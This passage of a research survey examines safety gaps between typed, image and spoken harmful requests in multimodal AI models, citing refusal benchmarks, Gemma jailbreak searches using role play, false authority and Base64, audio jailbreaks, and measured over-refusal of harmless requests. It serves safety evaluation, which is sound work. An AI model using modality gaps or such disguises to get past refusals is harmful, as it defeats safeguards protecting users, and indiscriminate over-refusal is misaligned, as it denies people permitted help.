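| GLM-4.1V-9B-Thinking | 79.2 | 71.8 | 67.8 | 61.7 |

(The second and third columns of figures keep the harmful text and add the image.)

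If joint training generally weakened refusals, the jointly trained models should refuse harmful text less often than the adapted ones. The six adapted models refused between 85.6% and 97.8% of it. Both Qwen3.5 variants were above that range, Gemma-4-31B was within it, and only GLM-4.1V was below it. Better safety training may have hidden a weakening effect, so the comparison cannot rule one out, but it gives no sign that joint training unavoidably weakens refusals.

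The mere presence of a picture can also affect the safety of native models. A blank image lowered GLM-4.1V's refusals by 7.4 points, the largest fall among all ten models, but raised Gemma-4-31B's by 3.7 points. Some of that extra caution is indiscriminate, since the model also refused 17.4% of harmless questions that came with an unrelated harmful picture, compared with 1.8% of those without one. Both Qwen3.5 variants refused 17.5% of such questions with the picture and less than 3% without it. GLM-4.1V refused only 3.5% with the picture, so its weaker safety came with less over-refusal.

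Li and colleagues also compared how the models represent safety internally. About five directions in a model's hidden states captured most of the measurable text safety signal, while visual safety required at least 50. A signal spread over so many directions is harder to locate and strengthen. The pattern appeared in both adapted and native models, so they concluded that the gap does not come only from how developers connect vision to the language model.

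That conclusion depends on using "native" broadly enough to include Gemma-4-31B. The newer models have strong text refusals and clear results by input type, but they are not known to be early-fusion designs. The group does not include Chameleon or Emu3, which are early-fusion designs, though one refuses almost every picture and the other refuses almost nothing.

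## Comparisons that try to isolate the design

Chameleon and Emu3 are both early-fusion models but scored very differently for safety on Uni-SafeBench, so comparing just one of them with an unrelated adapter-based model would give a misleading picture of early fusion. Models from different developers also differ in pretraining data, size, the amount of safety training and the inputs that training covered, any of which could explain a difference in refusals. Averaging over many models does not solve the problem, because native models are mostly recent and recent models tend to have more safety training. A difference between native and adapted models could therefore reflect their age rather than their design.

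Isolating the design requires models that differ in little else. Some published comparisons come close, though none holds everything else constant.

### The same design with different training

Zhang, Feng and colleagues (2026) provide some evidence on what happens when the training changes but the design stays fixed. In *A Blank Image Moves the Refusal Threshold of Vision-Language Models*, they tested 17 open models, five of them with reasoning both on and off, making 22 settings. They sent 655 harmful requests and 1,319 harmless ones that sound risky, first as text alone and then with a blank white image. No request mentioned an image, so a model that responded only to the words would treat both versions alike.

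They wanted to separate a model's general readiness to refuse from its ability to tell harmful requests from harmless ones. If H is the share of harmful requests refused, F the share of harmless requests refused, and z the function that converts a share into a position on the standard normal curve, then

refusal threshold c = −½ · [z(H) + z(F)]

shift = c(text only) − c(with image)

A positive shift means the image makes the model refuse more across the two sets of requests. The blank image caused a clear shift in 17 settings, positive in 10 and negative in 7.

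| Model | Harmful refused, text → blank image, % | Harmless refused, text → blank image, % | Shift |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5-7B, Clean | 61.8 → 29.3 | 20.9 → 4.8 | −0.85 |
| LLaVA-1.5-7B, Mixed | 87.2 → 95.4 | 56.8 → 71.9 | +0.48 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 96.9 → 98.5 | 50.3 → 77.6 | +0.52 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B, thinking variant | 97.5 → 93.4 | 50.8 → 27.8 | −0.54 |
| Qwen3-VL-32B | 97.1 → 97.9 | 40.6 → 42.5 | +0.09 |
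| Qwen3.5-9B, reasoning off | 99.2 → 99.1 | 87.4 → 83.9 | −0.11 (not clear) |
| Qwen3.5-9B, reasoning on | 95.8 → 95.3 | 57.6 → 52.2 | −0.08 (not clear) |

The VLGuard team's two LLaVA models have the same encoder, projector and language model. For the Clean version, the team removed harmful examples from LLaVA's training data. For the Mixed version, they added VLGuard's safety examples, which include images. The same blank image lowered refusals of harmful requests by 32.5 points in the Clean version and raised them by 8.2 points in the Mixed version. Refusals also changed in opposite directions in the standard and thinking variants of Qwen3-VL-8B, which share a design.

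An attached encoder therefore does not determine whether a blank image makes a model stricter or looser. Safety data is the obvious explanation for the difference between the two LLaVA versions, but each version is a single training run, and Zhang and colleagues do not explain why some models become stricter and others looser. Some of the Mixed version's extra safety also comes from refusing indiscriminately, since it refused 71.9% of harmless requests when they came with the blank image.

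These results also qualify the finding by Li and colleagues that a blank image had small effects on models from 2025. Refusals of harmful requests fell from 48.2% to 23.8% in Pixtral-12B and from 93.9% to 69.6% in MiMo-VL-7B-RL without reasoning. Developers can evidently avoid the effect, but some recent models still show it.

### From Qwen3-VL to Qwen3.5

The smaller shifts in Qwen3.5 could suggest that joint training makes refusals more stable. On its page for Qwen3.5-9B, Qwen credits the model's performance partly to "early fusion training on multimodal tokens". The earlier Qwen3-VL is the natural model to compare it with.

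However, several parts changed together between Qwen3-VL and Qwen3.5. *Revisiting Change VQA in Remote Sensing* (2026), which compares the two families on satellite images, reports that Qwen3.5 keeps a similar visual front end but drops a mechanism that fed image features into the language model at several depths. Qwen3.5 also replaces some of the standard attention layers with a different type. Qwen's "early fusion" therefore means that the company trained the model differently, not that it removed the encoder. The safety training may also have changed.

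The shifts are also hard to interpret. With reasoning off and requests given as plain text, Qwen3.5-9B refused 87.4% of the harmless ones and 99.2% of the harmful ones, so an image could hardly make it stricter. A larger blank image did cause a clear shift of −0.29. Qwen3-VL-32B, from the older family, shifted by only 0.09, so a small shift can occur without the newer training.

### Four generations of Gemma

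*Non-Monotonic Safety Alignment Across Gemma Generations* (Mitra, 2026) compared one model from each generation of Google's Gemma family. The figures below come from the November revision of the study, first released in June 2026. Gemma 1 and 2 accept only text, while Gemma 3 and 4 also accept images, so the series might show what happens to safety when a developer adds vision.

All the attacks were text prompts. An automated search started from 400 harmful requests and varied them for 200 rounds, using role play, false authority, Base64 and similar disguises. It kept the most successful prompt for each combination of strategy, encoding and type of harm. Llama-3.1-8B judged the replies, and an attack counted as successful if the model did not refuse and the reply was harmful. Mitra ran the search three times on each model and also sent each model the 400 original requests once.

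| Model | Accepts images | Attack success after search, % | Attack success, unchanged requests, % | Cybercrime, after search, % | Misinformation, after search, % |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 1 7B | No | 21.3 | 5.2 | 70.4 | 7.4 |
| Gemma 2 9B | No | 19.0 | 5.2 | 47.2 | 16.7 |
| Gemma 3 12B | Yes | 33.7 | 11.3 | 83.3 | 79.6 |
| Gemma 4 31B | Yes | 12.3 | 4.6 | 1.9 | 52.8 |

Attack success rose by 14.7 points from Gemma 2 to Gemma 3 and fell by 21.3 points from Gemma 3 to Gemma 4. Every run on Gemma 3 had a higher rate than every run on the other two models, but three runs per model are too few for statistical significance. When two models are compared, their six results can be split into two groups of three in 20 ways, and two of those separate the groups perfectly, so chance alone would produce a perfect separation one time in ten.

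The unchanged requests are a useful check because they were the same for every model, whereas the search produced different prompts for each. Gemma 3's rate on these requests was about 6 points above Gemma 2's, and sampling error on 400 requests is roughly 4 points. Gemma 3 12B was therefore probably less safe than Gemma 2 9B on typed requests. The size of the increase is less certain. Cybercrime and misinformation account for most of it, and when a larger judge reviewed 46 replies that the first judge had labelled harmful, it agreed on 18 of 21 about cybercrime but only 6 of 9 about misinformation.

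Mitra hypothesizes that the large architectural changes needed to add vision may have disturbed what safety training had taught the model about text. The study lists other explanations that the data cannot exclude, including a different mix of training data, a different recipe for safety training, and greater ability, which gives the search more to exploit. The models also differ in size.

The attacks contained no images, so the study did not measure a refusal gap. It is relevant to the joint-training claim that learning to process images weakens refusals of typed requests. *Language Models Can Explain Visual Features via Steering* (2026) notes that Gemma 3's 400-million-parameter encoder stayed frozen while the language model trained. This suggests that the language model was trained on images, so the step from Gemma 2 to Gemma 3 is not a clean case of attaching an encoder to a finished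 model either.

Gemma 4 is evidence against any claim that adding vision unavoidably weakens safety. The 31B model in the study also has a frozen image encoder, and Google DeepMind describes its pretraining and later training as similar to Gemma 3's, apart from a new reasoning mode. But it had the lowest attack success rate of the four. If vision did weaken Gemma 3, other changes more than offset this in Gemma 4.

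Zhang and colleagues found that adding a blank image raised refusals of harmful requests from 76.9% to 92.5% in Gemma 3 12B, the same model that did worst on typed attacks. The image may not be the reason, because neutral filler text raised refusals almost as much, to 90.7%.

### Gemma 4 with and without encoders

The Gemma 4 family allows a closer comparison of designs because its models come from the same developer and generation. The 12B model has no image or audio encoder, while the others have one or both.

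In the 12B, Google DeepMind cuts an image into squares of 48 by 48 pixels. Each pixel has three colour values, so a square is a list of 6,912 numbers, x. One matrix W converts it into a vector of the length that the language model uses for text, 3,840 numbers. The model then adds a vector p for the square's row and column and rescales the result:

h = normalise(W · x + p)

The whole step has about 35 million parameters and replaces an encoder of 550 million. The step for sound is simpler. A recording sampled 16,000 times a second becomes 40-millisecond frames of 640 numbers each, and another matrix converts each frame into a vector of 3,840 numbers. The frames need no added position information because they already arrive in order. The language model processes these vectors in the same layers as the text.

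In the 31B, an image first passes through a frozen 27-layer encoder that divides it into squares of 16 by 16 pixels. The encoder's output is then pooled in blocks of three by three, so each vector that reaches the language model covers 48 by 48 pixels, as in the 12B. The encoder has already analysed the image by this point, whereas the 12B's language model has to learn to do this itself.

According to the technical report, Google DeepMind trained the 12B model from scratch on data that included web pages, code, images and audio, rather than converting a finished text model. The model is therefore native as well as encoder-free. The report omits the proportion of images in the pretraining data, the stage at which they were added, and the number of safety training examples that contained images or sound.

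The safety results are too vague for a comparison. Google DeepMind reports that the models "produced minimal policy violations" on text and image inputs at every size, in tests without safety filters. It gives no violation rate for any model or input type, and the statement does not mention audio. Its model card for the family repeats the claim without figures. The results for Inkling, another open model that takes images and sound without large encoders, are also too vague. Thinking Machines Lab's *Inkling Model Card* (2026) states that the developers paid attention to whether safety "held consistently across text, audio, and image inputs", but it gives no scores by input type.

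Outsiders can download the Gemma 4 weights and run paired prompts, but they would need to allow for size because no sibling is the same size as the 12B. Google's *Gemma 4 12B the developer guide* describes its decoder as having the same structure as the 31B's, but the 12B has 48 layers and the 31B has 60. Outsiders could measure the refusal gap in all four siblings with encoders, see how it changes with size, and check whether the 12B departs from that trend. With only four points for the trend, they could not detect a small effect of the design.

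### How separate the inputs remain without an encoder

A model without an encoder can still process images largely separately from text in its early layers. Harwath, Raj and colleagues (2026), in *Encoder-Free Multimodal LLMs Learn Implicit Encoders*, gave Gemma 4 12B 1,000 speech recordings and varied the text and picture that accompanied each one. They compared the model's internal representations of the same recording across these variations, using a similarity measure with a maximum of 1. Similarity stayed well above 0.9 through the first 12 of the 48 layers, then gradually fell. Photographs with different captions gave nearly the same pattern.

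In a second experiment, Harwath and colleagues used questions that require both a picture and a recording to answer. They processed the text, picture and sound separately through the early layers and combined them only afterwards. The model answered as accurately as when all three were combined from the start. The researchers concluded that the early layers act as "implicit encoders".

What the attachment view predicts for the 12B depends on what causes the safety gap. If the cause is a separately trained, frozen encoder, the 12B avoids the problem because its early layers were trained with the rest of the model. But it still has a version of the problem if the cause is that images and text are processed separately before they meet. These experiments did not involve harmful requests, so they don't show whether the later layers connect both kinds of input to refusal.

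### Early and late fusion trained from scratch

Shukor and colleagues, mostly at Apple, came much closer to a controlled experiment in 2025, although they were studying capability rather than safety. They trained 457 models, most with 0.3 to 4 billion active parameters. The early-fusion models pass image patches through a single linear layer, while the late-fusion models use a separate vision encoder. The researchers trained both types from random weights on the same data, which by default was 45% image captions, 45% documents that mix text and images, and 10% plain text.

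The late-fusion models have an encoder, but it was trained together with the language model, so they are not adapter-based in the sense used here. Both they and the early-fusion models train on images from the start, so comparing the two isolates the effect of the encoder.

To compare the designs at different scales, Shukor and colleagues fitted a standard formula for the loss, the error a model makes when predicting the next token:

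L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

N is the number of parameters and D the number of training tokens. The other symbols are constants estimated from the trained models, and E is the loss that would remain however large N and D became. As the amount of computation, C, increased, the loss fell at almost the same rate in both designs, in proportion to C^−0.0492 for early fusion and C^−0.0494 for late fusion. Early fusion did slightly better in small models, and the difference shrank in larger ones. After further training on LLaVA's image instructions, models with 1.5 billion parameters averaged 47.6% accuracy with early fusion and 46.8% with late fusion on five tests of questions about images.

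The two designs are well suited to a safety comparison because they have similar capability, so a difference in refusals would be less likely to come from one model understanding pictures better. Shukor and colleagues also varied when images entered training. They took DCLM-1B, a text model trained on more than 2 trillion tokens, continued its training with images, and compared it with early-fusion models trained from scratch. The models trained from scratch matched it on captions after fewer than 100 billion multimodal tokens, but needed up to a trillion to match it on plain text and mixed documents.

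The study did not measure refusals, and its models would need more work before anyone could usefully do so. Their training included no safety stage, so they might refuse few requests of any input type and have a gap near zero. They are also poor at reading text in images, so many harmful requests drawn as text would be illegible to them. On TextVQA, which asks about words in photographs, the early-fusion model scored 28.1% and the late-fusion model 25.8%.

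Later work suggests that training larger sets of comparable models is practical. *Towards Physics of Multimodal Pretraining* (2026) reports controlled training runs of 100 billion to 2 trillion tokens on a 2.3-billion-parameter model. *More Than Seeing* (2026) builds on Shukor and colleagues' framework to compare types of training data under matched conditions.

### The missing experiment

A test of the three views would vary when image training happens, whether the model has an encoder, and which inputs the safety training includes. With two options for each, there would be eight combinations. Every model would train on the same text and images, though in a different order where the timing differs, and all the models would reach a similar level of understanding of both.

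Safety training should come last in all eight combinations. Otherwise, adding images later would overwrite earlier safety training, and the experiment could not separate that damage from the effect of unfamiliar inputs. Researchers could measure the overwriting separately by repeating the combinations that add images later, this time with safety training before the images.

The table lists each view's predictions. The attachment and training views' predictions are about the refusal gap, while the joint-training view's are about refusals of typed requests. Researchers would compare those refusals with the refusals of a text-only model given the same safety examples.

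| Images enter training | Encoder | Safety examples | Attachment view: gap | Training view: gap | Joint-training view: typed refusals |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Later | Yes | Text only | Large | Large | Unchanged |
| Later | Yes | Text and images | Small, but only after many image examples | Near zero | Unchanged |
| Later | No | Text only | Large if timing is the cause, small if the encoder is | Large | Unchanged |
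| Later | No | Text and images | Small | Near zero | Unchanged |
| From the start | Yes | Text only | Small if timing is the cause, large if the encoder is | Large | Lower |
| From the start | Yes | Text and images | Small | Near zero | Lower |
| From the start | No | Text only | Near zero | Large | Lower, perhaps lowest of all |
| From the start | No | Text and images | Near zero | Near zero | Lower, perhaps lowest of all |

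"Perhaps lowest of all" is an inference from the joint-training view. If the disadvantage comes from making one network learn both images and text, it should be greatest in models without an encoder to handle part of the visual processing.

The attachment and training views differ most in their predictions for a model that was trained on images from the start, has no encoder and received text-only safety training. The rows with images in the safety training distinguish them less well, unless researchers also count how many image examples each design needs to close its gap.

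Several existing models fit the first two columns of the table. LLaVA gained image input later, through an encoder. *Youtu-VL 2.0* (2026) describes Kimi K3 and DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash as trained jointly on images and text, with a vision encoder. Gemma 4 12B was trained on images from the start and has no encoder. Shukor and colleagues added image input to DCLM-1B later, also without an encoder. None of these models fits the crucial row, which also requires safety training known to contain only text. Chameleon and Emu3 do not meet that condition either.

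The experiment would be expensive but smaller than work researchers have already done. It would need 12 pretraining runs, four for text-only models and eight for jointly trained models, four with encoders and four without. The text-only models could serve as the control for typed refusals and as starting points for the later-trained designs, which would need eight shorter runs to add images. Applying the two kinds of safety training separately to each of the 16 multimodal models would produce 32 models to test. With four runs per combination, the probability that two groups would separate perfectly by chance is about 0.03, compared with 0.10 for the three runs in the Gemma study.

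Each model would then need paired prompts in several forms, including legible text in images and scenes without words. It would also need a blank image, a set of harmless requests and a test of image understanding. Without the test of image understanding, a jointly trained model that understands images poorly could seem to confirm the view that attached encoders cause the safety gap.

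## Whether speech shows the same pattern

A picture rarely conveys exactly the same request as a sentence, so it is hard to measure how refusals differ between pictures and text. Speech largely avoids this problem because a text-to-speech program can read a written request aloud word for word. If a model refuses the typed version and answers the spoken one, the wording cannot be the reason.

### Three ways to handle a spoken request

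Developers can build a voice assistant in three main ways. A cascade transcribes the recording with a speech recogniser and passes the text to a language model, which never receives the sound. The second way is the adapter-based design, with an audio encoder in place of an image encoder. The third is the natively multimodal design, which Gemma 4 12B uses.

The three views make different predictions about these designs:

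| Design | Attachment view | Training view | Joint-training view |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cascade | No gap, apart from transcription errors | No gap, apart from transcription errors | Typed refusals unchanged |
| Adapter-based | A gap, until further training removes it | A gap if safety training left out speech | Typed refusals unchanged |
| Natively multimodal | Little or no gap | A gap if safety training left out speech | Typed refusals weaker than in a comparable text-only model |

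Spoken words may produce internal states close to those of the same words in writing, so refusals learned from text could spread to speech even if they do not spread to photographs. A small safety gap for speech would therefore be only weak evidence against the training view.

Published labels do not always match these designs. *Evaluation of Audio Language Models for Fairness, Safety, and Security* (Aloufi, Gupta and colleagues, 2026) classifies models as cascaded, audio-text or "audio-native" according to where the model does its reasoning, and also by whether sound enters as continuous vectors or discrete tokens. Neither classification shows when sound entered training, so an "audio-native" model may have begun as a text model.

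### GPT-4o in 2024

OpenAI's *GPT-4o System Card* (August 2024) includes an early example of a developer comparing typed and spoken requests. OpenAI described GPT-4o as trained end to end across text, vision and audio, with one neural network processing all inputs and outputs. This fits the natively multimodal design, although OpenAI did not say when in pretraining it added audio.

OpenAI took its existing text safety tests and converted the prompts to speech with Voice Engine, its own text-to-speech system. GPT-4o replied aloud, and an automatic classifier scored a transcript of the reply. The card contains two sets of results:

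| Results | Measure | Typed | Spoken |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main text | Replies that were not unsafe | 0.95 | 0.93 |
| Main text | Harmless requests not refused | 0.81 | 0.82 |
| Appendix | Replies that were not unsafe | 0.99 | 1.00 |
| Appendix | Harmless requests not refused | 0.89 | 0.91 |

GPT-4o's safety score fell by two points with speech in the main results and rose by one point in the appendix. OpenAI did not explain why the two sets of results differ or give the number of prompts, but neither set contains a large gap. The scores for harmless requests show that GPT-4o did not stay safe on speech by refusing more requests of every kind.

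OpenAI concluded that its safety training on text output had carried over to audio. That would support the attachment view, but GPT-4o's later training also included audio. OpenAI trained it on diverse voices to keep its behaviour consistent across speakers, and taught it to refuse to identify people by voice. The deployed product also ran a moderation model over conversation transcripts, and the GPT-4o system card does not say whether this filter was active during the tests. The small gap could therefore come from joint pretraining, safety training on speech or the filter.

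OpenAI listed several limits of testing a model with synthetic speech and judging it by a transcript of its reply. Text-to-speech handles equations and code badly, so some errors may come from the conversion. Synthetic speech may also differ from real users' speech, because people vary their intonation, talk over one another and speak in noisy rooms. The transcript leaves out any problems with how the reply sounds.

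### Twelve models with typed and spoken requests

Outside researchers have since tested many more models. *JALMBench* (Peng, Liu and colleagues, 2025) is mainly a study of jailbreaks, but the team also gave 12 models 246 plain harmful requests, first as text and then as synthetic speech in a neutral American voice. GPT-4o scored each reply for harm from 1 to 5, and a score of 4 or 5 counted as harmful.

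| Model | How sound enters | Harmful answers, typed, % | Harmful answers, spoken, % | Difference, points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-Omni | Continuous encoder | 9.6 | 58.9 | +49.3 |
| VITA-1.0 | Continuous encoder | 12.6 | 41.5 | +28.9 |
| Freeze-Omni | Continuous encoder | 9.8 | 13.0 | +3.2 |
| DiVA | Continuous encoder | 5.3 | 7.7 | +2.4 |
| VITA-1.5 | Continuous encoder | 12.6 | 14.6 | +2.0 |
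| Qwen2-Audio | Continuous encoder | 6.9 | 7.3 | +0.4 |
| SALMONN | Continuous encoder | 38.2 | 38.6 | +0.4 |
| GLM-4-Voice | Discrete tokens | 18.7 | 19.5 | +0.8 |
| SpeechGPT | Discrete tokens | 29.8 | 20.7 | −9.1 |
| Spirit LM | Discrete tokens | 56.1 | 27.2 | −28.9 |
| GPT-4o-Audio | Undisclosed | 0.8 | 3.3 | +2.5 |
| Gemini-2.0-Flash | Undisclosed | 4.1 | 5.7 | +1.6 |

The average rate of harmful answers rose from 17.0% to 21.5% with speech, but LLaMA-Omni and VITA-1.0 account for the whole increase. Without them, the average falls by about 2.5 points. Part of that fall is misleading, since Peng and colleagues attribute the lower rates of SpeechGPT and Spirit LM on speech to their poor handling of audio. Rates for the other eight models changed by 0.4 to 3.2 points, mostly within sampling error for 246 requests.

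The gaps for the seven models with continuous encoders range from almost nothing to 49 points, so attaching an encoder is not enough to cause a large gap for speech. The two versions of VITA gave harmful answers to the same share of typed requests, but speaking the requests raised that share by 28.9 points in version 1.0 and by only 2.0 points in version 1.5. Some change between the versions evidently helped, although *JALMBench* does not isolate it.

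Peng and colleagues explain LLaMA-Omni's weaker safety on speech in two ways. In one passage they blame too little safety training on audio, and in another they blame an architecture that fails to carry text safety over to sound. To support the second explanation, they plotted the final hidden states of three models. LLaMA-Omni's harmful and harmless requests separated clearly when typed but formed a single cluster when spoken. Qwen2-Audio, which has a similar kind of encoder, kept harmful and harmless speech apart. Too little safety training could produce the same pattern as a flawed architecture, so we can't tell from the plots which explanation is right.

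*JALMBench* also concludes that turning sound into discrete tokens, and training on mixed sequences of sound and text, carries safety over from text to speech better than continuous encoders do. The evidence is thin and rests mainly on GLM-4-Voice, which cuts sound into tokens of 0.08 seconds and has almost equal rates for typed and spoken requests. But a separate comparison of voices in the same paper gives GLM-4-Voice's rate for the same spoken requests as 26.4% rather than 19.5%, which would widen the difference from 0.8 points to 7.7. Qwen2-Audio also had almost no gap, though it doesn't use discrete tokens.

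Representing audio as discrete tokens does not make a model natively multimodal. Peng and colleagues note that developers typically build audio models by extending a language model that has already had safety training, so their study mostly compares ways of adding sound to a text model.

### Newer models and different kinds of harm

Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *VoxSafeBench*, tested newer models on a larger set of requests covering 20 kinds of harm. They presented each request as text, as clean speech, and as speech with varied accents, ages, emotions and background sounds. They counted a reply as a refusal if it declined or redirected the user without giving harmful details. A second task measured whether models repeated, formatted or saved sensitive details such as card numbers and passwords, which the benchmark expects them to withhold. The English results were:

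| Model | Refused, typed, % | Refused, clean speech, % | Refused, varied speech, % | Credentials leaked, typed, % | Credentials leaked, clean speech, % |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi-Audio | 99.4 | 98.5 | 98.2 | 55.1 | 62.2 |
| MiMo-Audio | 93.3 | 94.3 | 93.9 | 81.1 | 82.1 |
| MiMo-Audio, thinking variant | 94.4 | 95.3 | 95.2 | 88.3 | 83.7 |
| Qwen3-Omni | 98.0 | 98.2 | 98.1 | 69.9 | 62.8 |
| Qwen3-Omni, thinking variant | 98.6 | 98.4 | 98.1 | 64.3 | 65.3 |
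| Gemini-3-Flash | 89.3 | 92.2 | 91.5 | 66.8 | 88.8 |
| Gemini-3-Pro | 82.5 | 92.1 | 92.3 | 19.4 | 81.1 |

None of the open models had a refusal gap larger than 1 point with clean speech, and both Gemini models refused more often when the request was spoken. The open models refused at least 93% of typed requests, so their rates had room to fall. Every request in this task was harmful, so the results cannot show whether some models are more reluctant to answer speech whether or not it is harmful. That is a real possibility, since *AOR-Bench* (2026) documents over-refusal in audio models. In its tests, a system prompt stressing safety generally raised refusals further.

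Wang and colleagues do not describe how these models process sound. Aloufi and colleagues class both Kimi-Audio and Gemini as audio-text models that use discrete tokens. Google, however, described Gemini 1.0 as receiving features from a separate speech network, which may not be true of Gemini 3. The near-zero gaps therefore cannot be attributed to any one design.

The results on credentials are different. Gemini-3-Pro leaked 19.4% of them when the request was typed and 81.1% when it was spoken, even though it refused ordinary harmful requests more often in speech. It is debatable whether repeating a user's own card number is harmful, but the model treated the typed and spoken versions differently. Misunderstanding probably doesn't explain the gap, because when Wang and colleagues asked Gemini-3-Pro whether the content was sensitive, it was about as accurate with clean speech (76.9%) as with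 text (73.9%).

The same network, with the same audio design, thus had a large gap for one kind of request and a reversed gap for another. The training view predicts this if Google's safety training covered spoken requests for harmful instructions but not spoken credentials. Google has not published what that training covered, so this is an inference. It is also possible that text safeguards depend on recognising the written format of a card number or password, which changes when someone reads it aloud.

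Jailbreaks also changed the size and direction of the gap. Kimi-Audio refused 78.0% of disguised single-message requests in text but only 63.3% in speech, while Gemini-3-Flash refused 17.4% in text and 47.7% in speech. Some of these attacks added urgency or distress to the voice, so the typed and spoken versions were not always equivalent.

### When the measure creates the gap

Aloufi and colleagues found less reassuring results for two adapter-based models, Qwen2-Audio and Microsoft's Phi-4-multimodal. They converted 100 requests from each of 14 harmful categories to speech, using one synthetic voice, and excluded replies that showed the model had misunderstood the request. In the remaining cases, Phi-4-multimodal refused about 50% of spoken requests and gave harmful answers to about 10%. Qwen2-Audio refused 46% and gave harmful answers to 11%.

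By their measure of relative decline, safety was about 31% worse with speech than with text for Qwen2-Audio and 22% worse for Phi-4. This seems to conflict with *JALMBench*, where Qwen2-Audio's rate of harmful answers rose by only 0.4 percentage points. However, the two studies used different requests and scoring, and a relative measure can make a small change look large. For example, a rise in harmful answers from 8.7% to 11.4% is an increase of 31% but only 2.7 percentage points.

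Aloufi and colleagues conclude that design causes these differences, noting that Qwen2-Audio uses learned adapters and Phi-4 uses a projection. But the two models come from different companies and also differ in their language models and safety training, among other things, so comparing them cannot show that the adapter is the cause. Aloufi and colleagues leave cascaded and audio-native systems for future work.

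No known study compares the three speech designs under equal safety training. A partial comparison would be fairly easy. Researchers can give the same model a recording and then a transcript of it, which compares direct speech with a cascade while keeping the language model and its safety training fixed. *Geometric Alignment without Functional Equivalence* (2026) did this with tests of ability. On one reasoning benchmark, transcribing first raised the accuracy of Qwen2.5-Omni by 7.5 points over direct speech, but left it 5.3 points below the original text. On another benchmark, transcribing first lowered accuracy. Repeating the procedure with harmful requests would show how much of a refusal gap disappears when the model receives a transcript instead of audio.

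### Training a moderator without one kind of input

Another way to test whether safety learned from text carries over to speech is to leave speech out of the training. Zhu, Wen and colleagues (2025) did this in *OMNIGUARD* with a moderation model, which labels content as safe or unsafe and explains its decision but does not answer users' requests. They built it by training Qwen2.5-Omni on more than 210,000 labelled examples of text, images, video and audio.

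Four further experiments each left out one input type and tested the moderator on that type. They measured its F1 score, which combines the share of unsafe items it catches with the share of its warnings that are correct.

| Input type | F1 when included in training | F1 when left out |
|---|---|---|
| Text | 88.1 | 84.7 |
| Images | 78.3 | 76.8 |
| Video | 78.9 | 76.6 |
| Audio | 64.6 | 65.1 |

Zhu and colleagues report average scores of 81.8 and 79.4, but those figures match the averages without audio. Including audio lowers them to about 77.5 and 75.8, so the average loss is still only about 2 points.

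The moderator did no worse on audio when its training included no audio. Zhu and colleagues traced this to the version trained without text, which did badly on a spoken copy of a written safety test and lowered the average for versions trained with audio. Written examples evidently helped the moderator judge the same kind of content in speech, which is hard to reconcile with a strict training view.

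Although the moderation training included no audio, Qwen2.5-Omni could already process sound, and it scored 78.8 on the spoken copy of the test before Zhu and colleagues trained it. Recognising harm is also easier than refusing to assist with it. Wang and colleagues found that Gemini-3-Flash labelled 78.4% of English typed jailbreaks as unsafe but refused only 17.4% of them. An assistant trained on text could therefore learn to recognise harmful spoken requests without learning to refuse them.

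### What a voice adds to the words

A recording includes accent, tone of voice and background noise, which a transcript leaves out. If these change a model's response to a harmful request, comparing text with one clear synthetic voice will not show the effect.

The speaker's voice seems to have little effect on how most models respond to harmful requests. In *JALMBench*, average rates of harmful answers stayed between 21.5% and 24.5% across speaker genders, accents, text-to-speech systems and recordings of six people. Rates for some individual models changed more. Spirit LM's rose from 27.2% to about 40% with British, Indian or Australian accents, while SALMONN's fell from 38.6% to 19.1% with a British accent. OpenAI found no variation in GPT-4o's safety behaviour when it compared its own synthetic voices with 27 English voice samples from speakers in many countries.

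The effect of noise is less well understood. OpenAI reported anecdotal evidence that poor recordings, background noise, echoes and interruptions made GPT-4o less safe, but gave no figures. The varied speech in *VoxSafeBench* barely changed refusals in English, but Wang and colleagues had discarded any clip that a speech recogniser transcribed with more than 5% of words wrong. This removed 9.2% of clips with African English accents, among others, so their results cover only speech that is fairly easy to understand.

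In other cases, the voice is the only sign of danger. A child and an adult can use the same words to ask how to drill holes in a wall, but the child should be told to find an adult. Wang and colleagues tested such requests after reminding each model that the speaker and background might matter. They then checked whether the model could recognise a child's voice when asked directly.

Qwen3-Omni recognised that the speaker was a child 90.0% of the time but took this into account in only 0.5% of its replies. Gemini-3-Pro recognised the child 83.1% of the time and responded suitably 39.5% of the time. When the request also stated the speaker's age in writing, Gemini-3-Pro responded suitably 85.0% of the time.

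This suggests that current safety training ties caution to words more strongly than to other sounds. It is not a refusal gap between paired prompts, because the written version contains information that the spoken words do not. A cascade would handle the child's request even worse, since an ordinary transcript omits the voice. To respond suitably, the cascade would need a recogniser that also recorded who was speaking.

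## What developers of frontier models disclose

Outsiders testing a commercial model usually don't know how it takes in pictures or sound, or which inputs its safety training covered. The developers know both, and when they release a model, they often publish a system card or model card that describes it and reports safety tests. Some cards give results for images as well as text.

A model card could include results on paired prompts, which would show whether the model has a refusal gap. It could also describe the model's design and safety training, which would help to connect any gap to one of the three views.

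### OpenAI's image-input test

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (September 2026) has a short section on vision, which reports how often the model responded safely to disallowed requests that combine text and images. GPT-6 Astra generally did better than GPT-5.6 Sol, the comparison model throughout the card. It did worse on hate, but OpenAI describes the drop as not statistically significant.

That description means chance could easily have produced a fall this large. How reassuring the description is depends on the number of requests. Suppose a category had 200 requests and both models handled about 95% of them safely. If the two results were independent, the margin of error on the difference would be about 4 percentage points, so the test would usually miss a real fall of 3 points.

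The measure is "safe completion", which is broader than refusal. OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) explains that earlier models learned either to help as fully as possible or to refuse outright, depending on whether the policy allowed the prompt. This worked for openly malicious requests, but worked badly when the intent was unclear, or in fields such as biology, where a general answer may be harmless and a detailed one dangerous. OpenAI therefore trained the GPT-5 models for safe completion, which means being as helpful as the safety policy permits, and judged the answer rather than the user's intent.

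Counting refusals would understate the safety of a model trained this way, and the gap in its refusal rates between input types could be close to zero only because it rarely refuses.

Image and text scores in the same card are not directly comparable because the tests use different requests. OpenAI first used the image test for ChatGPT agent, which came out before GPT-5. The main text test, Production Benchmarks, contains conversations that resemble difficult examples from real use. OpenAI built it around cases that its existing models did not yet handle well, and warns that the error rates do not represent ordinary traffic. If a model scored lower on text than on images, the selection of hard text cases could fully explain the difference.

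OpenAI made the text test harder because recent models had scored nearly perfectly on the older one, which, according to the GPT-5 card, no longer gave a useful signal of small changes in safety. Scores on an image test from the same period could also approach perfect, and two models with such scores would look alike even if pictures misled one more easily than the other.

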